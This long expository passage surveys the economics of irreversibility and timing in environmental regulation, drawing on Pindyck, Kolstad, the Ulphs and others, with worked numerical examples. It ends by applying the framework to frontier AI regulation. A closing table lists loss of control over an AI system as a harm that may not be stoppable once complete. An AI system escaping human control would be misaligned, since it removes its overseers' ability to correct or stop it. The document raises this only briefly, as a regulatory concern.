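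In the same issue of the journal, Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011) acknowledged that a subtle error had made formulas in both the 2000 paper and a 2002 paper incorrect. Their paper, *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, solved the problems numerically. A 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Environmental and Computational Economics*, had already shown that these problems have no exact formula.

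The draft's solution treats A as a constant, but the conditions at the trigger make A depend on the stock, which changes while the government waits. The size of the error depends on how fast the stock is changing. With the usual emissions, decay and discount rates and a volatility of 20%, the stock levels off at 15 million tons, where decay offsets new emissions and the original formula is correct.

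The original trigger is far too low when the pollutant stock is 1 million tons. A government should not adopt a rule while it can expect to gain by waiting slightly longer, and this requirement alone makes the correct trigger at least 2.8 times the original figure. Another year of emissions does little damage when the stock is small, and the benefit of the rule grows as the stock builds up. The original formula left out that growth, so a government following it at low stocks would act too early.

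### When the amount of pollutant is uncertain

A government may also be unsure how the stock of pollutant will change, for example because natural absorption varies. Pindyck modelled this by adding random shocks to the stock, with damage that rises with the square of the stock and a rule that costs $4 billion. The trigger is now a quantity of pollutant. The government should act when the stock reaches 13.05 million tons if the shocks are about 1 million tons a year, but wait until it reaches 25.75 million tons if they are 4 million.

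*Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Saphores, 2002) points out that such large shocks would sometimes push the stock below zero, which is impossible. Preventing this lowers the second trigger from 25.75 to 18.50 million tons. With this correction, more uncertainty still means a longer wait, but the trigger never rises above 21.33 million tons, twice its level without uncertainty.

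Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, got the opposite result by changing one assumption so that shocks grow with the stock. In their models, a small amount of uncertainty can either raise or lower the trigger, depending on how expensive the rule is relative to the damage it prevents. As uncertainty increases further, the trigger eventually falls to zero, so the government should cut emissions immediately, whatever the current stock.

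For example, let damage be the square of the stock, and suppose a rule would reduce the stock from 10 to 5. Without shocks, the rule reduces damage from 100 to 25, saving 75. Now add a shock of 2 in either direction, with equal odds. Average damage is 104 without the rule (the average of 144 and 64) and 29 with it, so the saving is still 75. If the shock is instead 20% of the stock, average damage without the rule is still 104, but with the rule it is only 26, because a smaller stock has smaller shocks. The saving rises to 78.

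If shocks have a constant size, uncertainty adds the same damage with or without the rule, so its only effect is to favor waiting. But if shocks grow with the stock, uncertainty makes the rule more valuable without changing its cost. In one version of the model, where shocks are proportional to the stock, expected damage becomes infinite once σ² reaches r + 2δ. With a discount rate (r) of 4% and a decay rate (δ) of 0.02, this happens at a volatility (σ) of about 28% a year.

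The two results are compatible. In the model with random harm per ton, greater volatility leaves the average harm unchanged, while in Saphores and Carr's models it raises the average damage that the rule would prevent. Which result applies depends on whether a larger accumulation also brings larger swings. Pindyck had expected the basic results to hold even if shocks grew with the stock, but they do not hold when shocks are large. Saphores and Carr suggest that greenhouse gases may bring larger swings as they accumulate, because higher concentrations could make temperature and rainfall more variable as well as raising average temperatures. Saphores adds that the climate models of the time could not predict how variability would change.

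### Learning whether harm is rising

In Pindyck's model, the government sees the state of the environment perfectly at every moment, which the economist Pablo Garcia calls a strong assumption. It also knows the trend in harm, an assumption that Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) drop in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*. In their model, harm per ton still fluctuates, but the government doesn't know whether its underlying trend is upward or downward. The rate is the same in either case. The government starts with a probability that the trend is upward and revises it by Bayes' rule as it observes harm. Random shocks obscure the trend, so the government learns its direction only gradually.

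A single level of harm is no longer enough to define the trigger, because a given level is more worrying if the government believes that harm is rising. The more confident it is of an upward trend, the lower the harm at which it should act. Basei and colleagues show that the rule can also be stated as a required level of confidence, which depends on the starting conditions and rises over time. The government adopts the policy the first time its confidence exceeds that level. The requirement rises because, in this model, if the government reaches the same confidence later, the current level of harm is lower. A government that stays unsure for long enough will probably never adopt the policy.

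Their numerical results agree with Pindyck's that more volatile harm and faster decay of the pollutant both delay action on average, among the cases in which the government eventually acts. But a wider gap between the two possible trends brings action forward, partly because the trends become easier to tell apart and partly because expected harm rises. If the two trends are equally likely and harm either grows or shrinks by 2% a year, expected harm after 50 years is about 1.5 times today's level, because growth adds more than decline takes away. At 1% a year, it is only about 1.1 times today's level.

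## Finding which irreversibility is stronger in climate models

In Pindyck's model, a government either adopts a rule or carries on as before. Real governments also choose how much to emit and how much to spend on abatement capital (equipment that reduces emissions), and they revise both choices as they learn. From the mid-1990s, several economists built models with these choices to test whether sunk costs or lasting harm should influence a government's decisions today more. Most of them studied climate change, which involves much of both, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and low-carbon power stations last for decades. The economists reached opposite conclusions, largely because they defined irreversibility differently.

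### Kolstad's two models

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) models a government that acts in two periods and learns more about the damage from a pollutant in between. Emissions cannot be negative, so the government cannot take the pollutant back out of the air in the second period, which is a reason to emit less today. But abatement capital wears out at a fixed rate, so the government also cannot quickly get rid of equipment it turns out not to need. That is a reason to invest less in abatement today, which means emitting more.

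According to *Reflections on Irreversibility* (Fisher, 2000), either limit, or both together, can change today's emissions if there is enough to learn. Which limit is stronger depends on how fast the gas decays compared with how fast the equipment wears out, and on how much damage the government expects. The longer the gas lasts relative to the equipment, the stronger the case for early cuts over holding back.

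That model gives the direction of each effect but not its size for any real pollutant. For climate change, Kolstad used DICE, economist William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. In the simulations, the government sets policy over 20 periods of ten years and gradually learns whether global warming is a "big" or a "little" problem. Only the sunk capital affected its early decisions, so under uncertainty it was better to abate less in the near term. Greenhouse gases build up slowly in the model, so a government that had done too little could make up for it by investing slightly more in later decades. The government did not want its emissions to be below zero in any scenario.

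Kolstad's paper on these simulations, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, also found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may encourage more flexibility. This fits Pindyck's result that a rule is easier to justify early if society can recover most of its cost.

### The binding-constraint test

Economists say that a constraint binds when it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise choose. In Kolstad's simulations the limit on emissions never bound, so it had no effect. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Alistair Ulph and David Ulph, 1997) turns this into a formal test, using a two-period model without abatement capital. If a government that expects to learn nothing would want negative emissions in the second period, then a government that expects to learn should emit less in the first period.

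A small example shows how the test works. Power stations can emit up to 100 tons of a gas today. Each ton is worth $10 to their customers, whether emitted today or tomorrow. Half of what they emit today will still be in the air tomorrow, when the damage occurs. The damage from one more ton rises in proportion to the amount in the air. The gas is equally likely to be mildly or very harmful, and the government will know which by tomorrow. It will then allow emissions until one more ton would do $10 of damage. There is no discounting.

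Suppose that one more ton of gas does $10 of damage once the stock reaches 120 tons if the gas is mildly harmful, or 60 tons if it is very harmful. If the government allows all 100 tons today, 50 will still be in the air tomorrow. It can then bring the stock to 120 tons by allowing 70 more, or to 60 tons by allowing 10 more. Each ton emitted today means half a ton less can be emitted tomorrow, which costs $5 however harmful the gas turns out to be. The government never wants to remove gas in either case, so it loses nothing by being unable to.

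Now suppose a very harmful gas does $10 of damage per extra ton when the stock is 10 tons, and therefore $50 when it is 50 tons. If the government allows 100 tons today and the news is bad, it will want to remove 40 tons but will not be able to. The last ton emitted today then costs $5 after good news and $25 after bad news. The average is $15, which is more than the ton is worth.

The government should instead allow 60 tons. That leaves 30 in the air, and the last ton costs $5 or $15, for an average of $10. If the government could remove gas tomorrow for $10 a ton, it would allow 100 tons today. Irreversibility therefore cuts today's emissions by 40 tons.

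The example also satisfies the Ulphs' condition. A government that expected to learn nothing would allow about 74 tons today and none tomorrow, and would still want to remove gas. The prospect of learning reduces today's emissions from 74 tons to 60.

The test gives only a sufficient condition, so irreversible harm may still matter when the condition fails. Pindyck describes one such case, in which the cost of cutting emissions rises more than proportionally with the size of the cut. A government might then make a cut now to avoid one twice as large later, at more than twice the cost, even if it would never want negative emissions. Kolstad's finding that a government can catch up later therefore depends on later cuts being cheap.

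The result also did not hold over longer horizons. Narain and Fisher (1998) report in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* that emissions were higher with learning than without it in the Ulphs' own simulations with many periods.

The same reasoning applies to equipment. Suppose the government learns that a pollutant is nearly harmless. If it would keep the equipment it has and only stop buying more, it loses nothing by being unable to sell what it has. Sunk capital matters if the government would want to reduce its stock faster than the equipment wears out.

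### Two opposite findings from the same economists

*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) included both irreversibilities in a two-period model with learning. Sunk capital reduced investment in the first period, and long-lasting greenhouse gases increased it. The effect of sunk capital was stronger, and Pindyck describes it as "much larger". He notes that the model's equations and numbers come from DICE.

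Narain and Fisher had reported the opposite five years earlier. In the abstract of their 1998 working paper, they reported a stronger effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases than from investment in abatement, contrary to earlier results. That paper used a different model and different definitions from their later work.

Narain and Fisher objected to both of Kolstad's definitions. Kolstad treated capital as sunk if it was durable, but durable equipment may be easy to sell or convert to another use. It also needs replacing less often, which lowers investment even if nobody regrets having bought it. Narain and Fisher called capital irreversible if its owner could not convert it into something else of value. Kolstad and the Ulphs treated the gas as irreversible if emissions could not be negative. Narain and Fisher also required a decay rate close to zero, since a gas that decays will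 eventually disappear. They cited an estimate that 13% to 18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for several thousand years.

The theoretical model in the 1998 paper describes an economy that settles into a steady state. People divide a fixed income between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement capital. They face a risk of catastrophe but learn nothing they could act on before it happens. They never have a reason to sell equipment they earlier had reason to buy, so whether they can sell it makes no difference in the long run. The limit on capital therefore fails the binding-constraint test because of the model's assumptions.

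A slower decay rate reduces emissions in this model because each ton does damage for longer. This would be a reason to emit less even if people knew everything in advance. It is therefore a good reason to act early, but not an option value, which would come from preserving a choice that people might want later. Halving the decay rate in Pindyck's two-date model had the same kind of effect.

Narain and Fisher then ran simulations in which people do learn and can respond. In the version where emissions do not affect the chance of a catastrophe, making capital harder to convert raised consumption by less than 1%. Making the gas last longer lowered consumption, and so did making both changes together.

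These simulations compared only partial irreversibility on each side. According to the paper's list of parameters, converted capital kept 50% of its value instead of 100%, and the gas decayed by 30% per period instead of 50%. A gas that loses 30% of its stock every period is far from permanent, and there is no reason to treat a 20-point change in decay as equivalent to a 50-point change in convertibility. Changes of different sizes might have produced a different ranking.

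A revised version, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999), left out learning and described its result more cautiously as "somewhat at odds with earlier findings". By 2000 Narain and Fisher had moved to the two-period model. Fisher told a conference that, loosely speaking, it gave more weight to the accumulation of gases and less to sunk capital than Kolstad and the Ulphs had. His remark can be read as comparing the model with earlier papers rather than comparing the two effects with each other. Sunk capital could have a weaker effect than Kolstad had found and still have a stronger effect than the gases, which is what the 2003 article reports.

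The 2003 result is the better guide to climate policy, because its model includes learning and uses numbers meant to describe the climate. But those numbers may have understated how long the harm lasts. Fisher points out that early versions of DICE removed carbon dioxide from the air at a constant rate, so concentrations fell to pre-industrial levels within a thousand years. In one calculation by natural scientists, concentrations were still nearly three times that level by then. Correcting this would strengthen the case for early cuts, but only at a low discount rate, since most of the additional damage is centuries away.

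### Giving irreversible damage its own option value

*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) argues that earlier comparisons favored the sunk cost of policy over the irreversibility of pollution. In Kolstad's simulations, the limit on emissions never constrained the outcome. In Pindyck's models, pollution is long-lasting, but emissions stay fixed until the government adopts the rule, so no one chooses how much to emit before then. In Pommeret and Prieur's view, only the sunk cost of policy had an option value in this work, so it is unsurprising that it proved stronger.

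They therefore let the government choose emissions continuously and assume emissions cannot be negative. Each ton emitted is worth b dollars to the economy. Yearly damage is θM², where M is the stock of pollution and θ fluctuates randomly with trend α and volatility σ, as in Pindyck's trigger model.

Begin with a government that can limit its emissions but has no way to remove pollution. One more ton adds 2θM to yearly damage. The present value of that damage is 2θM/(r + 2δ − α), where r is the discount rate and δ the decay rate. (The decay rate counts twice because both the additional ton and the stock around it shrink.) Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would allow emissions until this equals b, or until

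θM = ½(r + 2δ − α)b.

Under uncertainty, the government should stop sooner, at

θM = ½(r + 2δ − α)b × β/(1 + β).

The number β is positive and falls as volatility rises, so the last factor is always less than 1 and shrinks as uncertainty grows. This factor lowers the amount of pollution that the government should allow, because a ton emitted today uses up the option of emitting it later, when the government will know more about the damage. Pindyck's multiplier has the opposite effect, since it raises the benefit that a costly rule must offer.

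The result depends on damage rising faster than the stock. If damage were proportional to the stock, a ton emitted today would not make tomorrow's tons more harmful, and the government would only need to know the average damage per ton. Damage is proportional to the stock in Pindyck's two-date model, so widening the range of harm did not change the cost of ten more years of emissions.

Pommeret and Prieur then add a policy that the government can use once. It immediately reduces the accumulated pollution to the desired level, at a sunk cost of K dollars for every ton in the stock at that time. Because pollution is hard to undo, the government has a reason to emit less. But this second option gives it a reason to emit more, since a ton emitted today is less of a worry if the government may later pay to clean it up.

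The paper solves its equations numerically because they have no exact solution. It uses a discount rate of 5%, a decay rate of 0.005, a trend of 3% a year, a volatility of 20% and 7.14 for b. For K it uses 27.28, the carbon tax for 2005 in the 2007 version of DICE. The table gives the level of θM at which the government should stop adding to the stock. The first two figures come from the formulas above, and the last is an approximate solution of the paper's equations.

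| Case | Best level of θM |
|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation, ignoring both irreversibilities | 0.107 |
| Irreversible pollution, no clean-up possible | 0.069 |
| Both irreversibilities, K near 10 | 0.107 |
| Both irreversibilities, K = 27.28 | about 0.08 |

When K is near 10, the two effects cancel, and a government that ignored both would choose the right amount of pollution by luck. At lower values of K, the clean-up option is stronger and the best level of pollution is higher than in the ordinary calculation. At 27.28, irreversible pollution has the stronger effect, and the best level is roughly a quarter below the ordinary one. (The paper's introduction and conclusion both credit this to the irreversibility of policy, but the results section is clear that the irreversibility of pollution prevails.)

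A larger sunk cost therefore leads to less pollution in this model, because only the clean-up is a sunk cost, and the more expensive it is, the less the government can rely on it. Cutting emissions has no sunk cost here, which is why the result may seem to contradict Pindyck's findings. The government gives up b dollars for each ton it does not emit, and it can start emitting again whenever it likes.

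The model's result on when to clean up matches Pindyck's. At the baseline values, the government should wait until θM is about 2.3, nearly three times the level at which the damage avoided would cover the cost. More uncertainty raises this threshold but lowers the amount of pollution the government should allow in the meantime. A regulator can therefore both restrain the harmful activity early, where that is cheap to reverse, and delay a large commitment that is expensive to reverse.

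Pommeret and Prieur consider their result fairly robust, because K would have to fall by more than half to reverse it. But they expect the result to weaken if the government could clean up more than once.

A more serious problem is that their calibration appears to mix units. They obtain b by inverting the ratio of carbon emissions to economic output. In 2005 the world economy produced roughly $7,000 of output for each ton of carbon it emitted, so 7.14 appears to be in thousands of dollars, while 27.28 is in dollars. In matching units, K would be about 0.03, far below the level at which the two effects cancel. The best amount of pollution would then be higher than in the ordinary calculation, not lower. The model still shows that the option value of avoiding irreversible damage can outweigh the effect of a sunk policy cost, but it does not establish that this happens for climate change.

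Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou (2024) prove in *Optimal behavior under irreversibility risk and distance to the irreversibility thresholds* that, in one class of models, the threat of irreversible harm justifies more pollution rather than less when the stock of pollution is already close to the level at which natural decay stops.

### Assumptions that decide the answer

Anyone using such a model, or building one for another kind of harm, can predict much of its answer by checking a few assumptions:

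- **What people might want to undo.** Irreversible harm has its strongest effect if bad news would make a government want to remove harm that it cannot remove. Sunk spending has its strongest effect if good news would make it want its money back.
- **How easily a government can catch up.** If slightly more effort later makes up for too little now, waiting is safer. If the cost of catching up rises steeply, early action is worth more.
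- **How long each side lasts.** Slow decay of the harm favours acting early. Slow depreciation of the equipment favours waiting, provided that its owners cannot sell it or use it for something else.
- **How damage grows.** If damage rises faster than the stock, each addition makes later ones more harmful, and holding back has an option value. If damage is proportional to the stock, only its average matters.
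- **Which actions have sunk costs.** A model may include a cheap, reversible way to limit harm as well as an expensive, permanent one. The best time to start can be different for each.
- **Whether anyone learns.** Without new information that people can act on, a model can show that lasting harm is worse than brief harm, but it cannot measure the value of waiting.
- **What the comparison holds equal.** A claim that one effect is stronger means little if the two changes are of arbitrary size or the costs are in different units.

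## Allowing for a catastrophe

In most of the models described so far, damage grows smoothly as a pollutant accumulates. People who oppose waiting often have in mind a sudden, permanent loss, after which it is too late to adopt any rule. Pindyck concluded in his 2006 review that allowing for such an event can justify earlier and stricter limits on greenhouse gases, but only if its likelihood depends strongly on how much gas has accumulated.

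### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for t years is e^(−ht). Over 50 years, that chance is about 61% at a hazard rate of 1% a year and 78% at 0.5%.

Suppose society enjoys a benefit v every year until the catastrophe and nothing afterwards. A benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) because of discounting, and for e^(−ht) because society may not be there to enjoy it. Multiplying these factors and adding up all the years gives

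present value = v/(r + h).

The hazard rate therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With r at 4%, the benefit is worth 25v with no hazard, 22.2v with a hazard of 0.5%, and 20v with a hazard of 1%. A rule that cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.5% is therefore worth 2.2v, or just over two years of everything the catastrophe would destroy. With r at 1%, the same rule is worth 16.7v, because most of what it protects lies far in the future.

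Adopting the rule ten years late loses about 0.9v of its 2.2v benefit. This is a sunk benefit of acting now, which the government must weigh against the value of what it would learn by waiting. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or zero, the rule would halve it, and the government will find out which it is in ten years if the catastrophe has not happened by then. The rule is worth 1.1v on average, so it passes the ordinary test at any cost up to 1.1v. But if the whole cost is sunk, the government should adopt the rule now only if it costs less than about 0.63v. Between 0.63v and 1.1v, it should wait, even though the catastrophe could happen in the meantime, because there is a 50% chance it will learn that there was nothing to prevent.

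With a larger hazard, waiting is better over a narrower range of costs. If the hazard is either 10% or zero, the rule is worth 2.0v on average, and waiting is better only if the cost is between 1.7v and 2.0v.

### When pollution does not affect the hazard

These calculations assume that the rule lowers the hazard. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) studied what happens when the rule may not lower it. In their model, consumption emits a pollutant that accumulates, and a catastrophe can occur at random and permanently reduce welfare to zero.

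If the hazard of catastrophe is the same whatever people do, they should pollute more than they would if there were no danger, because they cannot postpone the catastrophe and have less reason to protect a future they may not reach. If the hazard rises steeply with the stock of pollutant, they should pollute less, because that lengthens the time they can expect to have left. If it rises only slowly, the best level of pollution can be higher or lower than it would be without the danger.

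A small example shows all three results. An activity is worth $1 million today but leaves pollution that does $55,000 of damage every year afterward. The discount rate is 4%, and society's total benefits are $100 million a year.

| Assumption about the catastrophe | Cost of the pollution | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe is possible | $1.38 million | Avoid it |
| Hazard of 2% a year, whatever people do | $0.92 million | Pollute |
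| The pollution also adds 1 in a million a year to the hazard | $0.94 million | Pollute |
| The pollution also adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the hazard | $1.19 million | Avoid it |

The constant hazard makes future damage count for less, so the pollution becomes worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile if it adds more than about 3 in a million a year to the hazard. Similarly, a constant 1% hazard has the same effect on Pindyck's two-date base case as raising the discount rate from 4% to 5%. At 5%, his rule failed even the ordinary test.

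Clarke and Reed's result for a constant hazard also depends on the catastrophe destroying everything. De Zeeuw and Zemel point out in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* that a heavily polluted society then has less to lose than a clean one. They model a shift that society survives, but after which the same pollution does more damage. Even a constant hazard then justifies polluting less, because today's emissions will still be there after the shift. In the example above, if a catastrophe with a 2% hazard doubled the yearly damage from the pollution instead of ending everything, the pollution would cost $1.83 million.

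De Zeeuw and Zemel also find that if the hazard of the shift rises steeply enough with pollution, people should aim for a lower stock before the shift than after it, because cutting pollution beforehand reduces the chance of the shift as well as the damage.

A possible catastrophe is a reason to adopt a rule only if the rule would make the catastrophe less likely or its aftermath less severe. Otherwise, the danger may be a reason not to adopt the rule.

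Preparing for a catastrophe can also involve sunk costs. For example, a low-lying country might build dikes, which help only if they are in place before the sea rises. De Zeeuw and Zemel show that a government should make such an investment at once if it is cheap and never if it is very expensive. If the cost is in between, the government should wait until pollution reaches a certain level, because preparation is worth more when pollution is higher. Having the option to invest also justifies higher emissions, even before the government uses it.

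Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, considered a hazard that rises with pollution. Their model is much like their 1998 one, and people in it learn nothing they can act on. When the pollutant decayed more slowly, people again invested more in abatement, unless the slower decay raised the hazard so much that they preferred to consume while they could.

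### A threshold at an unknown level

A catastrophe may happen because pollution crosses a threshold, rather than at random. If the government knew where the threshold was, it could choose to stay below it. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, studied what the government should do when it doesn't know. Without the threat, the government should move towards a single best level of pollution from any starting point. With an unknown threshold, there is a range of levels at which it should hold pollution steady, by allowing only as much new pollution as nature removes.

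Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 160 tons and crossing it costs $800 million. Without the threat, the best stock would be 100 tons. The gain from allowing one more ton is $20 million when the stock is zero and falls steadily to zero at 100 tons.

At 60 tons, one more ton is worth $8 million. The threshold must be somewhere in the remaining 100 tons, so the next ton has a 1% chance of crossing it, for an expected loss of $8 million. This equals the gain, so a government that starts with clean air should stop at 60 tons.

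Now suppose that pollution has already reached 80 tons. The government should keep it there. Another ton is worth $4 million but has an expected loss of $10 million, and cleaning up would not improve safety, because the government already knows that 80 tons is safe. The same reasoning holds for every level between 60 and 100 tons.

This caution does not come from the prospect of better information. As Tsur and Zemel explain in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, a government can learn where the threshold is only by risking crossing it, so it learns nothing by waiting at a steady level. Fisher and Hanemann noted this exception to the original argument about land.

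The result also holds only if the catastrophe follows as soon as pollution crosses the threshold. Narain and Fisher preferred to model the catastrophe as a random event because they expected a lag between the build-up of pollution and its effects. With a lag, 80 tons may be unsafe even if nothing has happened yet, so there may be a reason to clean up after all.

If the catastrophe is a random event, no level of pollution is completely safe, and there is again one best level. Tsur and Zemel find that if pollution raises the hazard, this level is lower than it would be without the danger. If the hazard is constant and the catastrophe costs the same at every level of pollution, the danger does not change the best level, however large the cost.

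Diekert, who models groups of people sharing a resource with a tipping point, notes that an unknown threshold can justify either more or less caution, depending on the cost of control and how much it reduces the risk.

### Sunk costs and a tipping point together

Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, use an optimal stopping model in which a rule has a large sunk cost, the government can choose when to adopt it, and waiting too long could trigger irreversible damage. None of the models above combines all three features. Like Pindyck, they note that sunk costs have often had a stronger effect than irreversible damage in earlier work, and they revisit that result with a tipping point. Damage becomes irreversible at a critical level in one version of the model and through a random event in another.

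They had introduced the basic idea in a 2014 talk, *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*. The timing of a policy depends on an economic threshold, which triggers its adoption, and an environmental threshold, at which the damage becomes irreversible. If the economic threshold comes first, the government acts in time to prevent the irreversible damage. Otherwise the damage is inevitable, in the sense that the policy was not worth adopting soon enough to prevent it.

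Some of the triggers calculated earlier show how uncertainty can determine whether a government acts before the damage becomes irreversible. With a rule that costs $4 billion, a government should act when the stock of pollutant reaches 13.05 million tons if the yearly shocks to the stock are small, but wait until 18.50 million tons if they are large. Suppose the damage becomes irreversible at 15 million tons. If the shocks are small, the government acts before that point anyway, so the sunk cost alone determines the timing. But a government that follows its usual trigger when the shocks are large will act too late.

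The usual trigger for regulation leaves out the damage from crossing the tipping point, so a government that knows about the tipping point should also weigh that damage against what it would gain by waiting longer. If the irreversible damage is serious enough to justify paying the sunk compliance cost early, the tipping point determines when to regulate.

Sims and Finnoff's example is the Asian carp, which has spread north through the Mississippi River and harmed commercial fisheries. A waterway connects the river to the Great Lakes, and the usual view is that carp established there could not be eradicated. But measures to keep them out also have large sunk costs. In a seminar version of the paper, Sims counted political inflexibility as part of the economic irreversibility. If a government expects to be unable to withdraw a policy, the economic threshold rises and the damage is more likely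 to come first.

The paper suggests that people may disagree about such policies because they define precaution differently or hold different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is. Someone who thinks people could later remove the carp from the lakes has much less reason to pay for a barrier now.

### How much tipping points raise the carbon tax

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) estimates the effect of tipping points on a real policy. It uses a version of DICE, the climate and economy model behind several of the earlier studies, with an unknown temperature threshold added. Crossing the threshold permanently changes the climate so that either each ton of carbon dioxide causes more warming, or the oceans and land absorb less of it and it stays in the air longer.

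In their base case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C of warming. As in Tsur and Zemel's model, temperatures the world has already reached are safe. The further the world warms without a catastrophe, the more likely each additional step is to trigger one. Another tenth of a degree has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold at 1°C of warming, and about an 8% chance at 3°C.

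Lemoine and Traeger identify two reasons why a possible tipping point changes the best policy. One more ton of emissions makes crossing the threshold more likely, and it may also do more harm after the crossing. Together, these effects raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. Without tipping points, the tax for 2015 was about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, and warming peaked at 3.3°C. With the strongest increase in warming per ton, the tax rose to $13.50 and peak warming fell to 2.8°C. With the strongest reduction in carbon dioxide absorption, the tax rose to $14 and peak warming fell to 3.0°C.

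A 45% increase may or may not justify acting now. As a rough comparison, suppose every figure for harm in Pindyck's two examples rises by 45%, so that average harm goes from $20 to $29 a ton. In the two-date model, acting now becomes better than waiting by about $0.47 billion, whereas waiting was better by $0.087 billion before. In the trigger model, $29 is still below the $32 needed to justify acting at once when volatility is 20%. But the government should now act at once if volatility is below about 17%, up from 6%. The carbon tax in Lemoine and Traeger's model has no sunk cost, so their 45% measures only the additional benefit of cutting emissions.

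The estimate also depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Lemoine and Traeger describe their tipping points as extreme cases and say that climate science gives no clear guidance on how to model them. They also found that the tax rises slightly further if the government especially dislikes risks whose probabilities are poorly known. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, notes that it is difficult to assign prior probabilities to many tipping points.

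### Expected harm and its spread

People who cite a possible catastrophe as a reason for early action may mean that it raises the expected harm, or that the harm is very uncertain. One of these arguments can support acting early when the other supports waiting.

In *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, Pindyck (2020) gives an example of higher expected harm. He assumes, purely for illustration, that warming of T degrees reduces GDP by the fraction 1 − 1/(1 + 0.01T²), and considers three possible futures, each with average warming of 2°C.

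| Possible warming | Probability (otherwise no warming) | Loss of GDP if it happens | Expected loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| 4°C | 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 8°C | 25% | 40% | 10% |

A 25% chance of 8°C of warming has a higher expected loss than a certain 2°C, because 8°C does far more than four times the damage. Society should therefore be willing to give up as much as 6% of GDP to have the certain 2°C instead. Pindyck calls this the insurance value of cutting emissions. It is larger if society is averse to risk, so that losing 10% of GDP is more than twice as bad as losing 5%.

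This is a reason to cut emissions even if nothing is irreversible and nobody will learn anything. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include it by calculating the loss at each possible temperature and averaging the results. An analyst who calculates the loss only at the average temperature will miss it.

If average harm stays the same, greater uncertainty affects timing only through irreversibility. When compliance costs are sunk, even a small chance of disaster can be a reason to wait. Suppose that harm after year ten in the two-date model has a 99% chance of being zero and a 1% chance of being $2,000 a ton. The average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $1.16 billion because the government will almost certainly learn that it does not need the rule. This is an extreme case of the good news principle.

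That calculation assumes society is indifferent to risk and that even the worst harm builds up gradually, so a government that waits can still prevent most of it. If a catastrophe could strike during the wait and leave nothing to protect, the hazard rate calculation applies instead.

Anyone who argues from a possible catastrophe should therefore check whether the estimate of average harm already includes it. Adding the catastrophe strengthens the case for acting now if the estimate left it out, but otherwise counts the same harm twice.

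### Where this leaves climate policy

Pindyck has twice reviewed what this research means for climate policy, and both times he declined to say which irreversibility is stronger. In 2006 he wrote that studies excluding catastrophes gave some evidence for moving slowly, while those including them suggested stricter limits. But the second group had mostly assumed the catastrophes rather than inferring them from evidence. He wanted economists and physical scientists to work together on how likely severe outcomes are and what would cause them.

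By 2020 Pindyck put more weight on insurance. He thought that its value was probably large, and that this alone was a reason not to wait. He could not say how large, because the uncertainty that makes insurance valuable also prevents anyone from measuring its value. Waiting had not reliably reduced that uncertainty either. Estimates of how much warming carbon dioxide causes had become more uncertain between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

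Pindyck still found it ambiguous which irreversibility matters more. He illustrated this with a choice between cutting emissions by 80% now and waiting 40 years to learn whether they do serious damage or none. The cut costs 6% of GDP each time society makes it. If half of today's emissions disappear during the 40 years, cutting now reduces the expected loss by only 4.5% of GDP, so waiting is better. If none disappear, it reduces the expected loss by 7.5%, so cutting now is better. If none disappear but the cut costs 8% of GDP, the two irreversibilities balance. He does not claim that any of these cases describes the real climate, since nobody knows what an 80% cut would cost or how much damage it would prevent.

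## Deciding which AI harms cannot be undone

A climate economist can look up roughly how slowly carbon dioxide leaves the air. Nobody has a comparable decay rate for AI harms, and people who call them irreversible mean different things. Some mean that nobody could switch the system off, and others that nobody could make good the damage. A regulator can separate these meanings by asking three questions about each harm:

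1. **Can anyone stop the cause?** Suppose the government learned tomorrow that a model was dangerous. How long would it take to end access, and how many working copies would remain?
2. **Can anyone repair the damage?** Harm done before the cause stops may fade, cost money to fix, or last forever. The answer plays the part of the decay rate in the pollution models.
3. **Would a rule on developers change the odds?** The harm may come from someone the rule does not cover, or the required safeguards may fail.

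A harm is a reason to regulate early only if the damage done while the government waits would last and an early rule would have made it less likely. A government loses little by waiting if people can stop the cause and repair the damage. If the rule would not make the harm less likely, acting early has no sunk benefit, even when the harm is permanent.

The table gives short answers for five harms that often come up in debates about frontier AI.

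| Harm | Can anyone stop the cause? | Can anyone repair the damage? | Would a rule on developers change the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through a company's servers | Yes, within hours | Depends on what users did first | Yes, unless users can switch to an uncovered model |
| Misuse of published or stolen weights | No | In part, as defenders adapt | Only before the release or theft |
| AI-assisted mass-casualty attack | Sometimes, before the attack | No | Only if the attacker needs a covered model |
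| Loss of control over an AI system | Not if the loss is complete | Unknown | Possibly, but the safeguards are unproven |
| Dependence on AI tools | Yes, over months | Mostly, at a cost | Very little |

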